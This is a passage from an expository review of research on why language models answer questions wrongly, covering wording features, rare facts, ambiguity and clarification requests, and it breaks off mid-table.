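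Refitting without one dataset at a time is a less demanding check than it sounds, because SQuAD, HotpotQA and TriviaQA supply about three quarters of all the questions. Leaving out any of the other ten datasets removes at most about 7%, so those refits were bound to resemble the full fit. Only leaving out one of the three largest could have changed the results much. The check also can't detect a bias that all the benchmarks share, such as questions that are vague only because somebody separated them from their passage.

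It is also unclear how much the check supports the figures in the table. Watson and colleagues report that query-scenario mismatch raised risk in every refit, but the table gives it a slightly negative weight (−0.064), so the refits seem to use the adjusted model.

### Plots that partly repeat the weights

Another set of results looks like separate confirmation. For each feature, Watson and colleagues plotted the cumulative distribution of risk for questions with and without it, then measured the widest gap between the two curves on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap was 0.72 for answerability, 0.66 for intention grounding and 0.56 for lack of specificity. Questions that lacked specificity had a median risk 42 percentage points higher than the others.

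But the risk shown in these plots is the fitted model's own prediction. A feature with a large positive weight raises the predicted risk of every question that has it, so the curves would separate even if the predictions were poor.

They can also make a weak feature look strong. The median predicted risk is 59 points lower for questions with a clear purpose than for those without one. But the feature's weight of −0.168 can, by itself, change the chance of Risky by at most about 4 points, so nearly all of the gap must come from other differences between the two groups, above all answerability.

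A different set of plots is better evidence because it uses the recorded labels rather than the weights, though it still relies on the tagger. Watson and colleagues grouped questions of similar length and compared the share of Risky labels with and without each feature. Vague questions were labeled Risky more often and answerable ones less often. The gaps were widest among short questions, which makes sense because a short question has few other words to make up for a missing detail.

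### Earlier work on formality and concreteness

Researchers had looked for patterns of this kind before. Rawte, Priya and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relationship between LLM Hallucinations and Prompt Linguistic Nuances*, gave 2,500 New York Times tweets as prompts to 15 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Paid annotators marked the hallucinated sentences in the output. The researchers scored each prompt on three properties:

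- Readability depends on the length of sentences and words. Short sentences of short words score highest.
- Formality goes up with the share of nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles, and down with the share of pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections.
- Concreteness is the average of published ratings for individual words, from 1 for abstract words such as "justice" to 5 for tangible ones such as "apple".

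More formal and more concrete prompts went with fewer hallucinations, while the results for readability were mixed. The paper shows this in charts comparing prompts with low, middle and high scores on each property, but it gives no weights. It also analyzes each property separately, so the link between formality and fewer hallucinations could be due to concreteness, or the reverse.

The opening example in that paper also shows how easily making a question clearer can give away part of the answer. Asked "Who owned the ships in the Boston Tea Party?", a model replied that they were British-owned. It correctly answered the improved version, "Which American merchant owned the ship Dartmouth in the Boston Tea Party?" The new question is more concrete, but it also reveals that the owner was American, which is what the model had got wrong.

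*"Sorry, Come Again?" Prompting*, a follow-up by Rawte, Priya and colleagues (2024), covered 21 models and 52,500 generated passages. Readability was again a weaker signal than the other two properties. But this time, models hallucinated least on prompts with concreteness scores between 2.2 and 3.3, and did worse on prompts that scored higher.

These results agree loosely with the later weights. A prompt full of pronouns scores low on formality, and a vague prompt often scores low on concreteness, so anaphora and lack of specificity partly overlap with low formality and low concreteness. The agreement can't be exact, because "Tell me about Tesla" is vague even though Tesla is a tangible thing.

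### Length and complexity in newer studies

*Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions* (Ni, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested how Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, responds to requests for help with mental health. GPT-4o wrote the 2,075 requests from combinations of a user's background, topic, situation and tone. Three people checked each reply. They found that 6.5% of replies contained false or invented clinical content and 13.2% left out advice the user needed.

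The researchers then paired each message that drew a hallucination with one that did not but had a similar background, topic and tone. In the 76 pairs they could form, the messages that drew hallucinations were harder to read (a US school grade of 12.7 against 10.1) and longer (21.9 words against 17.1). In the 135 pairs for omissions, the messages that drew omissions were also harder to read and longer, and they had more ambiguous pronouns and more subordinate clauses (an average of 0.53 against 0.29).

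That result matches the positive weights for anaphora and clause complexity, in a different model and with human judges. But the match holds for omissions, not for hallucinations, and Watson and colleagues used a yes-or-no judge, which could not have separated the two.

Language models also failed more often on longer mathematics problems. In *Too long; didn't solve*, Cabrera, Saxton-Knight and D'Arcy (2026) gave 607 new problems to five language models, with five attempts each. The rank correlation between a problem's length and its failure rate was 0.28. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between the five language models, problems with twice as many words had a failure rate about 8 percentage points higher.

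Cabrera and colleagues also measured the length of solutions written by human experts, and found a slightly stronger correlation (0.32) than for problem length. The models never saw those solutions, so this correlation must reflect how much work a problem takes, not confusion caused by the length of the text. The correlation with problem length probably reflects the same thing, at least in part. The researchers call both associations modest and descriptive. Their collection is also unusual because they kept only problems that two strong models had already failed to solve.

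*Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025) compared the questions that 24 models got right and wrong in a test of knowledge about the senses. The questions they got wrong were significantly longer, but typically by only one to three words. Average question length ranged from about 14 to 55 words across tasks, and the comparison did not control for task, so such a small difference could easily come from the mix of tasks.

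The results for length in the 369,837 questions are mixed. Longer questions were Risky more often within the abstractive format, but length made almost no difference within the extractive format. Over the whole collection, longer questions were Risky less often, which is possible because the formats differ so much in both length and risk. Among questions of a similar kind, most of these studies find more errors on the longer ones, but the medical comparison is an important exception.

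After matching for dataset, Molavi and colleagues also found that hard questions were no more likely than the rest to describe a patient's case, and mentioned laboratory results about equally often. Yet across eight model configurations, accuracy was 30.0% on the hard questions and 70.3% on the others. The gap remained when the questions were translated into Swedish, at 28.8% against 66.8%. Translation replaces the words but keeps the topic, the reasoning and any vagueness in the original. Molavi and colleagues didn't measure vagueness or negation, so their results don't contradict the larger weights. The results do suggest that something other than length or vocabulary often makes a question difficult for a model.

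### Rare words and false premises

Rare words are weakly associated with wrong answers, with an odds ratio of 1.10. The sensory test in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* gives no reason to think this is too low, because for most of its 24 models, the words in wrongly answered questions were more common on average than those in correctly answered ones.

A broad tag can also have a small weight even when some of the questions it covers often get wrong answers. Presupposition has an odds ratio of only 1.06. The tagger found a presupposition in 87% of questions, and most of these assumptions are presumably true, as in "Central America's Panama seceded from which country in 1903?" False assumptions are much more likely to lead to wrong answers. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on 270 programming prompts, some of which mentioned software packages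 that don't exist. For ten of the twelve prompts about nonexistent packages in npm, a large public library of JavaScript code, at least 16 of the models answered as if the package existed. A tag for any presupposition groups a few questions like these with many harmless ones.

In the same study, differences between prompts explained 34% of the variation in whether a model hallucinated. That is a rough upper limit on how much wording features that affect all models alike could explain on this test. They probably explain a good deal less, because prompts also differ in topic and premises. The other 66% depends on the model, on how particular models react to particular prompts, and on chance.

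Some of a question's difficulty comes from things other than its wording, such as how widely known the answer is. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) compared models with human players on Japanese quiz questions. The models were much less accurate when the answer had no Wikipedia entry, while the humans' accuracy hardly changed. Watson and colleagues did not record how widely known an answer is. The closest feature they recorded was domain specificity, which had an odds ratio of 1.003.

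## Do specialised terms make wrong answers more likely?

Watson and colleagues found almost no sign that language models do worse on questions that need specialist knowledge, though one would expect them to. The tag for domain specificity has a weight of 0.003 with a standard error of 0.009. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of weights reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about −0.015 to 0.021. Taken at face value, this means the tag changes the odds of a worse outcome by about 2% at most.

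The result was similar after adjusting for the other tags, the dataset and the task format. Tagged questions were more likely than untagged ones to be Risky, by 0.1 percentage points under one method and 0.6 points under another. For rare words, the differences were 1.5 and 0.9 points.

The tag's rank correlation with risk is −0.013, which is significant only because the sample is so large. Its square is 0.00017, so the tag accounts for less than 0.02% of the variation in risk. Even this small association disappears after controlling for the questions' other features, which is why the tag's weight isn't significant (p = 0.69).

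An average association near zero can result from larger associations that cancel out. When Watson and colleagues split their results by task format, domain-specific questions became more common as risk rose in one format and less common in another. They suggest that the association depends on how familiar the model is with the field, but they did not measure familiarity.

### What did the tagger count as specialised?

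The tagger marked 81% of the questions as domain-specific, which is implausibly high for a collection of mostly trivia and encyclopedia questions. To reach 81%, roughly three quarters of the questions in SQuAD, HotpotQA and TriviaQA would need the tag, even if every question in the other datasets had it.

The rubric may explain why the tag is so common. Its first criterion is that a question requires knowledge or terminology from a discipline such as law, medicine or finance. Its second is "A layperson would likely consult an expert/reference". Most people would have to look up the answers to most trivia questions, so a tagger that gave the second criterion much weight would tag nearly all of them.

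One published example of a tagged question asks what to call a series of biochemical reactions that turn a given reactant into a specific end product. The wording is specialised, but the answer (a metabolic pathway) is in any introductory biology textbook and will have appeared many times in a model's training data. One untagged example is "Fado is a type of folk music found in which country?", which many people would also have to look up.

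The tag for rare words is more selective. Its rubric covers "niche jargon or low-frequency lexical items", so it overlaps with domain specificity. If the tagger applied all three criteria, a tagged word must also have a much more common synonym. As with negation, a question keeps its tag even if the paraphrases that the model answers lose the feature. For example, "rhabdomyolysis" could become "muscle breakdown". If rare words do confuse models, their odds ratio of 1.10 may therefore be too low.

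### Rare words, technical fields and obscure facts

A question can contain a rare word, belong to a technical field or ask about an obscure fact, and these properties often occur separately. "What does heteroscedasticity mean?" contains a very rare word, but statistics textbooks define it. "Interpret Section 230 immunity in the context of platform moderation" is a legal question in fairly ordinary words. A question about Adam Kalai's birthday needs no technical vocabulary, yet DeepSeek-V3 answered it incorrectly three times.

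*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) also lists low-frequency knowledge and domain-specific knowledge separately among the areas where models persistently fail. The "long tail" is the huge number of facts that each appear only a few times in the training text.

If technical vocabulary were a good sign of an obscure fact, it should predict wrong answers even if it did not cause them. In Watson and colleagues' data it barely does (the correlation is −0.013), probably because the tag for technical vocabulary does a poor job of separating obscure facts from well-known ones. Adjusting for answerability may also have hidden some of the association in the statistical model, since the tagger may have marked questions as unanswerable when it did not know the answer. This cannot be the main reason, because the correlation is not adjusted for answerability.

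### Facts that training text rarely mentions

The evidence that obscure facts lead to wrong answers is much stronger. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) built a test called PopQA from about 14,000 facts in Wikidata, a public database. Each fact links a subject to an answer through one of 16 relationships, such as the one between a film and its director. The researchers wrote one question template for each relationship and inserted the subject's name. Questions about directors therefore differ only in the film's title, so differences in accuracy among them can't come from the template's clause structure, negation or vagueness.

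The measure of popularity was the number of monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. For almost every relationship, models answered more accurately when the subject was more popular. The largest model, a version of GPT-3, answered 35% of all questions correctly but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects. A model with 6 billion parameters answered about 15% of those 4,000 correctly, so using a much larger model helped little on them.

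Questions about a subject's country were an exception. Accuracy was high and did not depend on the subject's popularity, probably because a name often indicates the country. A model can therefore correctly answer a question about an obscure subject without having learned the fact.

Page views are an indirect measure of what is in a model's training text. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, searched the text itself. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They did the same for questions from TriviaQA, which Watson and colleagues also used. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

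It matters that the documents contain both names. When a question's two names appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents mentioning only one of them no longer predicted accuracy. A model may be trained on many documents about a person and still get a particular fact about them wrong.

Kandpal and colleagues also considered whether questions about rare facts are harder in general. They looked at how accurately human annotators answered Natural Questions, another collection. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the pattern for models. This suggests that the questions are easy to understand, so confusing wording is unlikely to explain the models' mistakes. It does not show that the facts are easy to know, because the annotators could read the relevant text.

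### Removing the documents and training again

These results could still reflect some other difference between rare and common facts. To test this, Kandpal and colleagues changed the training data and kept the questions the same. They first trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a large collection of web pages. They then grouped TriviaQA questions by their number of relevant documents and sampled 100 from each group. They deleted every document relevant to those questions, about 30% of C4, and trained a second model on the rest.

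The second model was much less accurate than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that had few, so removing the documents made little difference there. The questions were worded identically for both models, so the wording cannot have caused the drop.

The experiment has two weaknesses. The search for documents was imprecise. In a sample of 300, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some that was relevant. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general. Kandpal and colleagues say they account for this by looking only at questions whose documents they removed, but comparing these with other questions would have been a better check. Still, a slight general decline is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

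### Do current models still struggle with rare facts?

Both studies tested models that are now very old. Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts. That estimate looks far too pessimistic given how newer models perform, though they still do worse on rare facts than on common ones.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to test separately whether a model has stored a fact and whether it can recall it. To test storage, they showed a model the article up to the point where the fact appears, then had it either complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. To test recall, they removed the article and asked four questions, two in one direction ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?") and two in the other ("Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk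 club?"). They counted a fact as recalled only if the model answered each of the four questions correctly in most of its gradable attempts.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. The table compares Gemini 3 Pro's results for facts from the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages. "Thinking" means the model works through intermediate steps before it answers.

| Gemini 3 Pro | Least-viewed fifth | Most-viewed fifth |
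|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without thinking | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Stored facts recalled with thinking | 83.4% | 95.9% |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of facts that the model had stored and could recall without thinking, which was about 60% for the least-viewed facts and 84% for the most-viewed. The odds ratio for failure is therefore about 3.6. This is larger than the 2.38 for lack of specificity, but the two are not strictly comparable, because the 3.6 contrasts the two extremes of popularity and requires success on four questions.

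Most of these failures therefore aren't due to a missing fact, so a better question could in principle help. But rewording had little effect when Calderon and colleagues compared questions that stayed close to Wikipedia's wording with more natural versions. They ran 104 statistical tests across the 13 models, and none showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. Both versions were clear, however, so these results don't cover vague or tangled questions.

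The direction of the question did matter. When answering without thinking, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts if the question followed the order of the original text and 74% if it reversed that order. Reversed questions were at no disadvantage in multiple-choice form, so the models could often recognise an answer that they could not produce. The name in a question seems to work partly as a cue for retrieving the fact, and some names are better cues than others. None of Watson and colleagues' features measures the direction of the question.

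In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on facts from web pages that standard quality filters would remove. Each of the 1,094 questions has two documented answers because sources disagree. For example, some sources give Mother Teresa's birthday as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August. A response failed if it gave neither documented answer or if it included a wrong one.

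The three strongest models (Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) failed on 2.2% to 2.7% of questions, but gave both documented answers only about half the time. Small models did far worse, with the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 failing on 81%. The strongest models therefore have some information about most of these facts, but a benchmark with a single reference answer could still mark some of their responses wrong. For example, a model that answers 27 August will fail if the reference answer is 26 August.

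Pan and colleagues also wrote two versions of each question, one that named its subject and one that described it, for instance as the Albanian-born nun who founded the Missionaries of Charity and won the 1979 Nobel Peace Prize. Across eight leading models, the share of questions on which they gave both answers differed by 0.65 percentage points between the two versions, which was not statistically significant. This is about the closest the evidence comes to testing what happens when plain language replaces a specialised term and the fact stays the same, although the terms here were names, not jargon.

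### Does the field matter?

The fields where models do worst are not always the most technical. Averaged over Pan and colleagues' models, the share of questions with both answers was 38.7% for people, organisations and events, 12.0% for government and civic affairs, and 6.2% for consumer products and services. Outright failures made up about 32% in each of the last two fields. Questions about vote counts and product prices use everyday words, but each figure may appear in only a few documents. Pan and colleagues suggest that models do better on famous people and events because developers often include Wikipedia in the training data and repeat it several times.

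They also checked this against the web pages behind the questions. Models failed less often when more pages supported the more common answer, and gave both answers more often when more pages supported the less common one. These are associations in one collection of web pages, since model developers rarely publish their training text.

Difficulty also varies widely within a technical field. Molavi and colleagues compared hard and easier questions that were all medical, so tagging the questions by field could not have separated the two groups. The gap in accuracy remained after the questions were translated into Swedish, which suggests that particular English terms didn't cause it.

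In law, the best-known failures involve invented cases. Watson and colleagues mention two US lawyers who were fined in 2023 for submitting fake court citations from ChatGPT. To cite a case correctly, a model has to produce the right name, court and date, which may appear in very few documents. A model can get these details wrong even if it interprets legal terms correctly.

### How a model registers an unfamiliar name

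When a model is asked for a fact it hasn't learned, it can decline to answer or make something up. Research on models' internal workings suggests that which it does depends partly on whether it recognises the name in the question.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied three small open models, which were the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2 and the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. They asked each Gemma model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong.

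A language model represents each word or piece of a word in a question as a long list of numbers. Ferrando and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks each list into a sum of simpler patterns, only a few of which are active at a time. They found one pattern that was active almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown ones. Both patterns held for all four kinds of subject.

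Small changes to a name could switch the active direction from known to unknown. This happened when "Michael Jordan" became "Michael Joordan" and when the film title "12 Angry Men" became the made-up "20 Angry Men". The unknown direction was also active more often on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

This alone would show only that the directions accompany familiar and unfamiliar names. To test whether they affect the answer, Ferrando and colleagues changed the model's internal state as it read the question:

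$$x^{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d$$

Here $x$ is the model's list of numbers at the end of the name, $d$ is one of the two directions, and $\alpha$ sets how much of $d$ to add. The researchers made this change both at the end of the name and at the tokens that mark the end of the user's instruction, using 100 questions about unknown subjects and the chat version of the smaller Gemma model.

Adding the unknown direction made the model decline nearly every question, and could make it decline even a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known direction slightly reduced refusals. For example, the unmodified model declined a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but with the known direction added it made up an answer. In another test, the researchers altered the model's weights so that it could no longer write to the unknown direction, and refusals fell sharply.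 As a control, they added ten randomly chosen directions.

The unknown direction also weakened the model's ability to look up facts. Parts of the model called attention heads normally extract facts about a subject from its name and carry them to the end of the question, where the answer begins. The unknown direction made these heads attend less to the name.

These experiments are good evidence of a causal effect, though the added vector was very large, about twice the size of the model's internal state at that point. The effects were weaker in the two larger models. The study covers only names, so it is unclear whether a technical term such as "heteroscedasticity" would produce the same signals.

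Anthropic's 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. According to Anthropic, Claude declines to answer by default, but when it recognises a name, internal features for known entities suppress this default and it answers. A familiar name, such as that of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, may suppress the refusal even when the model hasn't learned the specific fact requested, and the model is then likely to make one up. This fits Kandpal and colleagues' finding that models can struggle with rarely discussed facts, even about subjects that many documents mention.

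### When can a term itself mislead?

Jargon is a poor sign that a model lacks knowledge. Much of it comes from textbooks that appear many times in training data, and many obscure facts can be asked about without it. A better predictor of errors is how often documents mention the subject together with the answer. Since the answer is usually unknown in advance, the number of people who view the subject's Wikipedia page is a practical substitute.

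A term can still cause a mistake directly. A familiar name could lead a model to answer when it should decline, as in the Karpathy example. A misspelled or altered name could make a model decline a question it would otherwise get right, and the J.P. Morgan judge would usually mark that refusal as wrong. A rare synonym might do the same if the model learned the fact under a more common term, although none of these studies tested that.

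Replacing a technical term with everyday words could also lower accuracy if the documents that contain the answer use the technical term. Cho and colleagues found that adding definitions of the terms in every question lowered GPT-4o's average accuracy from 68.1% to 65.8%, so jargon does not seem to be a general obstacle for that model. A term is more likely to mislead when it has several meanings. For example, "Tell me about Mercury" could be about the planet or the metal, while "Mercury's orbital period is what?" is clearly about the planet.

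## Does ambiguity produce false answers, or answers to a different question?

"Tell me about Mercury" is unclear because "Mercury" has two meanings. Questions can be unclear for other reasons, and Watson and colleagues have a separate tag for each.

| Problem | Example | Why there is no single answer | Tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word has several senses | "Describe the function of a cell" | It could be a biological cell or a prison cell | Polysemous words |
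| A word has nothing to refer back to | "When did he land on the moon?" | The question doesn't say who "he" is | Anaphora |
| A time, place or scope is missing | "How many goals did Argentina score in the World Cup?" | Argentina has played in many World Cups | Lack of specificity |
| Nobody can know the answer | "Will Stock X crash next month?" | The meaning is clear, but the future is unknown | No "answerability" tag |

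The questions about the moon and the World Cup come from *CLAMBER* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024), a test set of about 12,000 queries. The other two come from the tagger's instructions.

Adding a detail would fix the questions about the cell, the moon and the World Cup, but no rewording would help with the stock question. A model that answers it with a confident "yes" is making something up.

The tags overlap. The cell and moon questions have several plausible interpretations, so they could also be tagged as lacking specificity. The weight for that tag therefore reflects more than missing details.

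Some ambiguity can't be seen in the question itself. For *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) took questions that people had typed into Google and asked annotators to search Wikipedia for every plausible answer. One question was when the first Harry Potter film came out, which could mean its London premiere on 4 November 2001 or its release in cinemas on 16 November. More than half of the questions in the development and test sets had more than one answer.

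*Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) separates ambiguity that is detectable from a question's wording from ambiguity that is detectable only with knowledge of the subject. Watson and colleagues' tagger is given only the question, so it probably misses much of the second type. That may be one reason it labeled only 18% of questions as lacking specificity, although the question collections also differ. If so, the "specific" questions in their data include many with more than one true answer.

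### True answers marked as wrong

Suppose a question has two reasonable readings and the reference answer covers only one. If 30% of a model's answers follow the other reading, and every answer is correct for the reading it follows, the recorded error rate is 30%.

More generally, let $q$ be the share of answers that follow a reading the reference doesn't cover, and $f$ the share of false answers among the rest. Then

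$$\text{recorded error rate} = q + (1-q)f.$$

With $q = 0.3$ and $f = 0.1$, the recorded rate is 37%. If answers under the other reading are also false 10% of the time, the model makes false statements only 10% of the time.

It doesn't take many such answers to produce a large odds ratio. The odds ratio of 2.38 for lack of specificity would raise a 20% chance of a wrong answer to 37%. If 20% of answers were false for both vague and specific questions, the same increase would appear once about 22% of the answers to vague questions followed a different reading and were marked wrong. This calculation doesn't show that this happened, but the odds ratio alone is no evidence that vague questions produce more false statements.

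The effect on the risk labels depends on whether a model's answers to a question all follow the same reading. Suppose again that all answers are true, and that each of the six answers to a question independently has a 30% chance of following a different reading from the reference. Then 12% of questions would be Safe, 81% Borderline and 7% Risky. But if all six answers to each question follow the same reading, and that reading differs from the reference on 30% of questions, then 30% would be Risky and the rest Safe.

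Models seem to default to certain readings of an ambiguous question. Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* that models tend to answer for the best-known possibility, such as the US version over the British one or the film over the radio series.

The benchmarks contain real cases of this problem. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, cite a TriviaQA question that asks who wrote the piece called "The Wedding March" or "Here Comes The Bride". These are two different pieces, the first by Mendelssohn and the second by Wagner. The reference answer is Mendelssohn, so Gemini 2.5 Flash's answer, Wagner, was marked wrong.

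People also disagree about the answers to such questions. Min and colleagues report that when several annotators answered the same Google questions, their answers agreed only 49.2% of the time, in large part because of ambiguity. This figure comes from matching the text of the answers, so some of the disagreement may be only in phrasing.

### What happens if any reading counts?

A better test would accept a true answer to any reading of the question. Su and Cardie (2026) come close to this in *Knowing but Not Showing*. They gave ten models 1,000 AmbigQA questions, of which 575 were ambiguous, and marked the answers in more than one way. The averages in the last column are calculated from their figures.

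| Correct answers, without passages | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous questions | 67.5% | 68.7% | 64.9% | 54.0% |
| Ambiguous questions, usual marking | 53.4% | 53.2% | 54.8% | 46.2% |
| Ambiguous questions, any reading accepted | 64.2% | 63.5% | 64.9% | 56.0% |

Under the usual marking, GPT-4o does 14 points worse on ambiguous questions. When a correct answer to any reading of the question counts, the gap shrinks to 3 points, and on average across the ten models it disappears. Most of the apparent harm from ambiguity in this test therefore seems to come from models correctly answering a different reading of the question.

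The more generous marking could hide some real harm, because a question with four acceptable answers is easier to get right than a question with one. The generous score is also harder to interpret because Su and Cardie describe it in two ways. The table follows their fuller description, in which the model answers the ambiguous question. A shorter description suggests that the model answered clarified versions and needed to get only one of them right.

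### Questions separated from their passages

Some SQuAD questions are vague only when researchers ask them without their passages. "Where did this pattern come from?" is clear beside a paragraph about one pattern, but without that paragraph nobody could tell which pattern the question refers to.

Removing the passage makes the question vague and also takes away the text that contains the answer, so comparing SQuAD with and without passages can't separate these effects. A third version that names the pattern in the question but still leaves out the passage could separate them. Any improvement from the original question to that version would come from clarity, and any further improvement from restoring the passage would come from the information in it.

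Su and Cardie's results give a rough estimate of how much added information helps, apart from making the question clearer. When they added Wikipedia passages retrieved for each question, average accuracy rose from 54% to 67% on unambiguous questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones. The unambiguous questions were already clear, so the passages must have helped mainly by supplying facts. GPT-4o, which could already answer more of the questions, gained only 5.4 points on unambiguous questions and 2.8 on ambiguous ones.

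Another complication in Watson and colleagues' data is that the tagger is given the question without its passage, so it should label "this pattern" vague in both formats. In the extractive format, however, the passage settles the meaning before the model answers. The tag therefore covers some questions that are unclear to the model and others that are unclear only without the passage.

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied the queries that three junior researchers sent to a research agent, a system that searches for documents and writes a report with citations. They looked at 203 cases in which one of the three had rewritten a query after an unsatisfactory answer. In 176 of them, the final version contained information missing from the first. The missing information included the scope in 45% of the 176 cases, a precise technical term in 37%, and a preference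 about the answer in 33%. These cases all began with failed queries and came from only three people, so they don't show how often queries in general are vague.

### Do models notice ambiguity and ask about it?

A model could avoid the problem by asking what the person means, but early work suggested that models were bad at this. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Alisa Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that models often did worse when a question had several interpretations, according to Su and Cardie. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) provided 5,653 ambiguous questions, each paired with a clarifying question, for testing this skill directly. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues found that ChatGPT and several open models still had trouble identifying ambiguous queries. Giving the models worked examples or having them analyze the query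 first helped only slightly.

Su and Cardie argue that models can often recognize ambiguity but don't act on it. When they asked GPT-4o whether each question was ambiguous, it classified 80% of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous, but also 62% of the unambiguous ones, which is weak evidence that it could tell them apart. GPT-4 instead missed most of the ambiguity, classifying 94% of the unambiguous questions correctly but only 15% of the ambiguous ones.

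The evidence that models rarely ask for clarification is much stronger. When Su and Cardie simply gave the models the questions to answer, GPT-4o asked for clarification on 0.5% of the ambiguous ones. The highest rate was 4.9%, from Claude 3.5 Haiku, but it asked slightly more often about unambiguous questions (5.4%), so its requests had little to do with whether a question was ambiguous.

Newer models also tend to answer ambiguous questions without first asking for clarification. Dutta and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 without telling them that the questions might be ambiguous, and both usually attempted an answer immediately. Wen and colleagues removed all the important details from queries to research agents. GPT-5.4 then asked for clarification in 13% to 18% of runs, depending on the benchmark, while two smaller models trained for research did so in at most 2%.

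Agents sometimes stated an assumption and carried on. In three of the four conditions that Wen and colleagues compared, these answers lost more quality than answers that showed no awareness of a gap. As Wen and colleagues point out, agents may notice a gap mainly when it is serious, and a serious gap would lower the quality of the answer anyway, so the comparison doesn't show that stating assumptions does harm.

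### Supplying the missing detail

Huang and colleagues tested whether clearer questions get better answers. They took 3,824 questions from four benchmarks and had a small language model pick out the underspecified ones. It marked 16% of TriviaQA questions and 53% of those in FRAMES, a set of questions that require several facts. On 150 questions that a linguist had checked, the model was right 77% of the time.

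GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash then rewrote the underspecified questions to remove the ambiguity, and each answered the questions the other rewrote. Neither saw any passages. The table gives the average score from a language model judge that allowed partial credit.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, rewritten | Gemini, original | Gemini, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 58.0% | 73.4% | 54.9% | 68.1% |
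| HotpotQA | 42.2% | 61.3% | 45.3% | 60.5% |
| TriviaQA | 84.3% | 92.8% | 84.3% | 87.6% |
| FRAMES | 27.2% | 51.5% | 42.0% | 54.6% |

A second measure, based on the words an answer shares with the reference answer, also showed large gains. GPT-4o's score rose from 37.0% to 57.3% on Natural Questions, although Gemini's fell slightly on TriviaQA.

The main weakness is that the rewriting model saw the reference answer, so Huang and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound. They checked that the new questions shared few words with the answers, but a clue can reveal an answer without using its words. If the answer is Manchester City, adding "owned by an Abu Dhabi investment group" makes it much easier to guess. Some of the gain could come from clues like this, which a person who didn't know the answer couldn't have added.

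For each ambiguous question, AmbigQA has a clarified version for every reading, each with its own reference answer. In Su and Cardie's data, GPT-4o answered 55.4% of the clarified versions correctly, barely more than the 53.4% it scored on the ambiguous originals. Across the ten models, average accuracy was lower on the clarified versions (42.8%) than on the originals (46.2%).

This doesn't mean that clarity is useless, because the clarified versions cover every reading, including obscure ones. A person who asks when the new season of *Family Guy* comes out probably wants the next one, but AmbigQA also has questions about the release dates of seasons 14, 15 and 16. When a question is ambiguous, a model will often answer the reading it is most likely to get right, and a clarified question allows only one reading. The clarified questions are clearer on average but may also be about less familiar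 facts.

### What does a gain in accuracy show?

Adding a detail changes what a question asks, so accuracy can rise without the model making fewer false statements. Suppose 80% of a model's answers are true whichever reading of the question it follows, but 30% of its answers follow a reading the person didn't intend and are marked wrong. The recorded accuracy is 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%. If an added detail makes every answer follow the intended reading, accuracy rises 24 points to 80%, while the share of false answers stays at 20%.

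Let $c$ be the accuracy of answers that already follow the intended reading, and $c'$ the accuracy once the detail has put every answer on that reading. The gain is then

$$c' - (1-q)c = qc' + (1-q)(c'-c).$$

The part $qc'$ comes from answers that switch to the intended reading, and the part $(1-q)(c'-c)$ comes from better answers to a question the model had already understood. In the example, $c$ and $c'$ are equal, so the whole gain comes from switching. Huang and colleagues didn't record which reading each wrong answer followed, so their gains can't be divided this way.

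Both kinds of gain help the person who asked, since someone who wanted the cinema release date has no use for the premiere date, even if it is correct. But only the second kind supports the claim that vague wording makes models give false answers to the question they are answering.

### Letting the model ask

Dutta and colleagues tested clarification in conversation by simulating a user who had one reading in mind for each of 1,142 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA. The user revealed the missing detail if the model asked for it or answered based on the wrong assumption.

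| GPT-5.4 on AmbigQA | No special instruction | Told to ask about ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
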